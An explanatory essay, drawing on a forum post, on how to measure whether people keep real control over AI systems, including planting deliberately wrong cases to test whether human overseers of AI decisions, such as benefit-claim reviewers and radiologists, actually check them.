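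*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on a discussion forum, raises a more general objection to measuring disempowerment by how much people use AI. If every programmer used AI to write code, the usage figures would be the same whether they had lost control of their work or gained a powerful tool. The post suggests also interviewing people and asking whether they feel disempowered. But asking would miss a loss of control that people hadn't noticed, because they would say they were fine.

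The post also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. Someone with an unlabeled remote control for the universe would formally have enormous power but could not use it. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind has more control than one who types prompts and picks the best result. A commenter adds that a piano lets a musician do far more than she could with her voice alone, so a technology that people depend on can still empower them.

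### Testing whether overseers still decide

Many institutions promise that a person will check an AI's decisions. That person may have stopped checking, and the approval rate would not show it. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions about benefit claims and gets 10 wrong. An official who catches eight of the errors approves 99.2% of the decisions, compared with 100% for an official who approves everything without reading it.

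The forum post proposes testing overseers with cases they ought to reject. If a supervisor adds 20 clearly wrong decisions to the pile, the first official would probably reject about 16 of them and the second none. An official who misses all 20 probably has less than a 14% chance of catching a similar error.

Airports already do something similar. Security software projects images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of ordinary bags, and managers record how often screeners spot them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran this kind of test on 27 radiologists, who assessed mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to about 46%.

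The time overseers spend on each case can also reveal a problem. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. Reporters needed internal records to find the review times, and few organisations publish such figures.

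Regularly planting errors to test the officials who approve AI decisions still seems to be only a proposal. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and warns about relying on them too much, but it doesn't require such tests. A government could adopt the method cheaply, since it needs only the ordinary workflow and someone to write the false cases.

Passing the test would not prove that people were in control. Another commenter on the post points out that such tests mostly catch failures that someone expected. Officials might also notice an error and keep quiet because they fear liability, or object too slowly to change anything. A fuller test would follow each rejected case to see whether the decision was reversed.

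Even good measures of human influence would help only if people looked at them. When Chen and Yang gave students in Beijing free access to blocked news, most ignored it until someone encouraged them to look. Campaigners, journalists or truthful AI advisers could encourage people to look at figures on human influence, but the polls suggest they would get more attention by talking about electricity bills first.
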